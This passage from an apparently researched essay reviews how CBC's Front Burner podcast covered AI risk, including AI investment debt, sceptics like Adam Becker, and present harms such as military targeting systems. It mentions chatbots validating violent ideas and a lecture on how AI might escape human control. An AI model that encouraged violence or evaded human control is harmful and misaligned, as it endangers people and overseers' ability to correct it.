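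For years the big technology companies could pay for data centres out of their own profits. More recently they have borrowed, sometimes through separate companies that own the buildings and carry the debt. In October 2025, for example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture of about $27 billion for a data centre in Louisiana. If the income from AI falls short, the losses reach lenders and pension funds that did not intend to invest in AI. The chips in these data centres also go out of date within years, whereas railway track laid during a Victorian bubble could be used for decades.

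None of this shows whether AI is dangerous. Britain's railway investors lost fortunes in the 1840s, and the railways still changed the country. A crash could reduce the risk for a while by making it harder to fund the largest models, or increase it by pushing struggling companies to cut safety work first. A person can consistently believe that AI shares are absurdly expensive and that AI may one day kill everyone. CBC conflated the two issues in its February question to Heaven, treating fear of a bubble as a reason to doubt talk of AI's power. That fear is a fair reason to be suspicious of the people selling AI, but finding out whether the systems can do what the sellers say requires testing them directly.

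Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, came closer to doubting the extinction risk itself. He appeared in August 2025 to discuss *More Everything Forever*, his book about the futures that technology billionaires are planning, from Mars colonies to superintelligence and eternal life. According to Front Burner's notes, Altman was stockpiling land, gas masks and gold to prepare for a rogue AI that could destroy civilisation. These details seem to come from a 2016 *New Yorker* profile, in which Altman also mentioned engineered viruses and nuclear war, so they are weak evidence of what he believed nine years later. Becker is persuasive when he treats these visions as an ideology that suits rich men. But a belief that suits them could still be true, and Bengio did not share the billionaires' business interests.

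Many people who worry about AI's present harms think it is quite powerful enough already, so it is misleading to count them as sceptics too, as sometimes happens. Alex Panetta, a former CBC Washington correspondent and *Front Burner* guest host, was on sabbatical studying AI when he appeared in the episode *Is AI making you dumb?* on 1 April 2026. The 27-minute episode covered his own use of AI and the technology's effect on people's ability to think critically. The programme had approached this subject before through universities. In August 2023, it cited an American survey in which one in five students said they had used AI for school work. In 2025, it cited a KPMG survey of more than 400 Canadian students, in which around 60 per cent used AI in their assignments. The surveys covered different countries, so the increase is only a rough guide.

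Panetta's concern would matter even if AI never improved again. It also has some bearing on loss of control, because people need to notice when a machine is wrong, and those who have stopped practising the skills themselves may not. That link is plausible, but much else would have to go wrong before weaker student essays led to human extinction.

Other present harms have cost lives. In April 2024 the reporter Yuval Abraham explained his investigation into Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to identify people to bomb in Gaza. According to Front Burner, his intelligence sources said it had at one stage marked 37,000 potential targets, about 10 per cent of them in error, which would be some 3,700 people. Israel disputes several parts of the investigation. In March 2026 Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, discussed the reported use of Anthropic's Claude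 in the American and Israeli war on Iran. CBC's notes mention nearly 900 targets in the first 12 hours and a strike on a girls' school that killed at least 165 people, but don't establish what part, if any, Claude played in choosing the school.

Front Burner discussed a Canadian case in February 2026, after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had suspended the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over descriptions of gun violence, and employees had debated whether to tell the police but did not. The guest, Maggie Harrison Dupré of *Futurism*, talked about how chatbots can validate violent ideas and why there wasn't a louder call for regulation. The case has little to do with superintelligence, but it raises the question of what a company owes the public when it sees a warning sign that nobody outside can see, which also matters for catastrophic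 risk.

### How much attention the programme paid

*Front Burner* had not given the pause letter or the extinction statement its own episode, and its coverage in the summer of 2023 was similar. On 22 June, Bengio and Yann LeCun debated existential risk in Toronto, where the podcast is based, but that day's episode was about the missing Titanic submersible. AI came up that summer mainly through other stories. The podcast's listing from mid-June to mid-August includes episodes on AI and the Beatles, the Hollywood actors' strike, in which actors objected to studios using AI to reproduce their likenesses, and Worldcoin, an eye-scanning cryptocurrency project that Altman co-founded. On 31 August, CBC wrote that "the ChatGPT hype cycle has died down a bit".

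A daily news programme needs events to report, so this does not necessarily show a lack of interest in extinction. Hinton's departure, Altman's firing and the agents' break-in all centred on people or companies, which gave producers more to work with than an open letter. The subject also had to compete for airtime in an exceptional year for news, which included Canada's worst wildfire season on record and the killing of a Sikh leader in British Columbia.

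In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), an episode of another Canadian podcast, suggested that people had begun using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and "just stopped talking about the end of the world". Its guest, Nate Soares, was still talking about it. That explanation describes the wider mood after 2023 quite well, but it doesn't quite fit *Front Burner*, which had never discussed the subject very much.

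Coverage of AI in general grew. Between late spring 2025 and early April 2026 the programme ran at least a dozen episodes mainly about AI or the AI industry, compared with one between early March and mid-June 2023. The later episodes included one about antisemitic posts by Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, two with Murad Hemmadi of *The Logic* on the industry and Canada's strategy, and one on local resistance to data centres. The programme certainly ran other AI episodes outside those months, so these figures are not a complete count.

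The guest most like Bengio was Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, who spoke to Front Burner (2026) for almost 30 minutes on 11 May 2026. Harris, a former Google employee, argues that the industry is in a dangerous race without proper checks. CBC introduced the episode with polls showing that Canadians were increasingly concerned about AI, and noted that many people had little choice about using it because their jobs now required it. Harris is an advocate and technology ethicist, so he can describe the pressures on companies better than he can predict how a future model would behave.

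Each of these AI episodes had one advertised guest, though *Front Burner* does sometimes put opponents together. In September 2025 it held what CBC called "a spirited debate" about the future of the New Democratic Party, and that December two writers argued over whether Prime Minister Mark Carney had betrayed the climate movement. The AI guests who disagreed appeared months apart, Becker in one August and Harris the following May, so only a regular listener would hear both. Poisson or a guest host may well have put the other side's case during the interviews, but they would have had to do it from notes, in under half an hour, against someone who had spent years on the subject.

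Elsewhere at CBC, the long-form programme *Ideas* devoted 54 minutes in February 2026 to a lecture by the AI researcher Owain Evans on how AI might escape human control and how people could prevent it (CBC, 2026). The notes also referred listeners to a feature interview with Hinton, who thinks AI should develop "maternal instincts" towards people.
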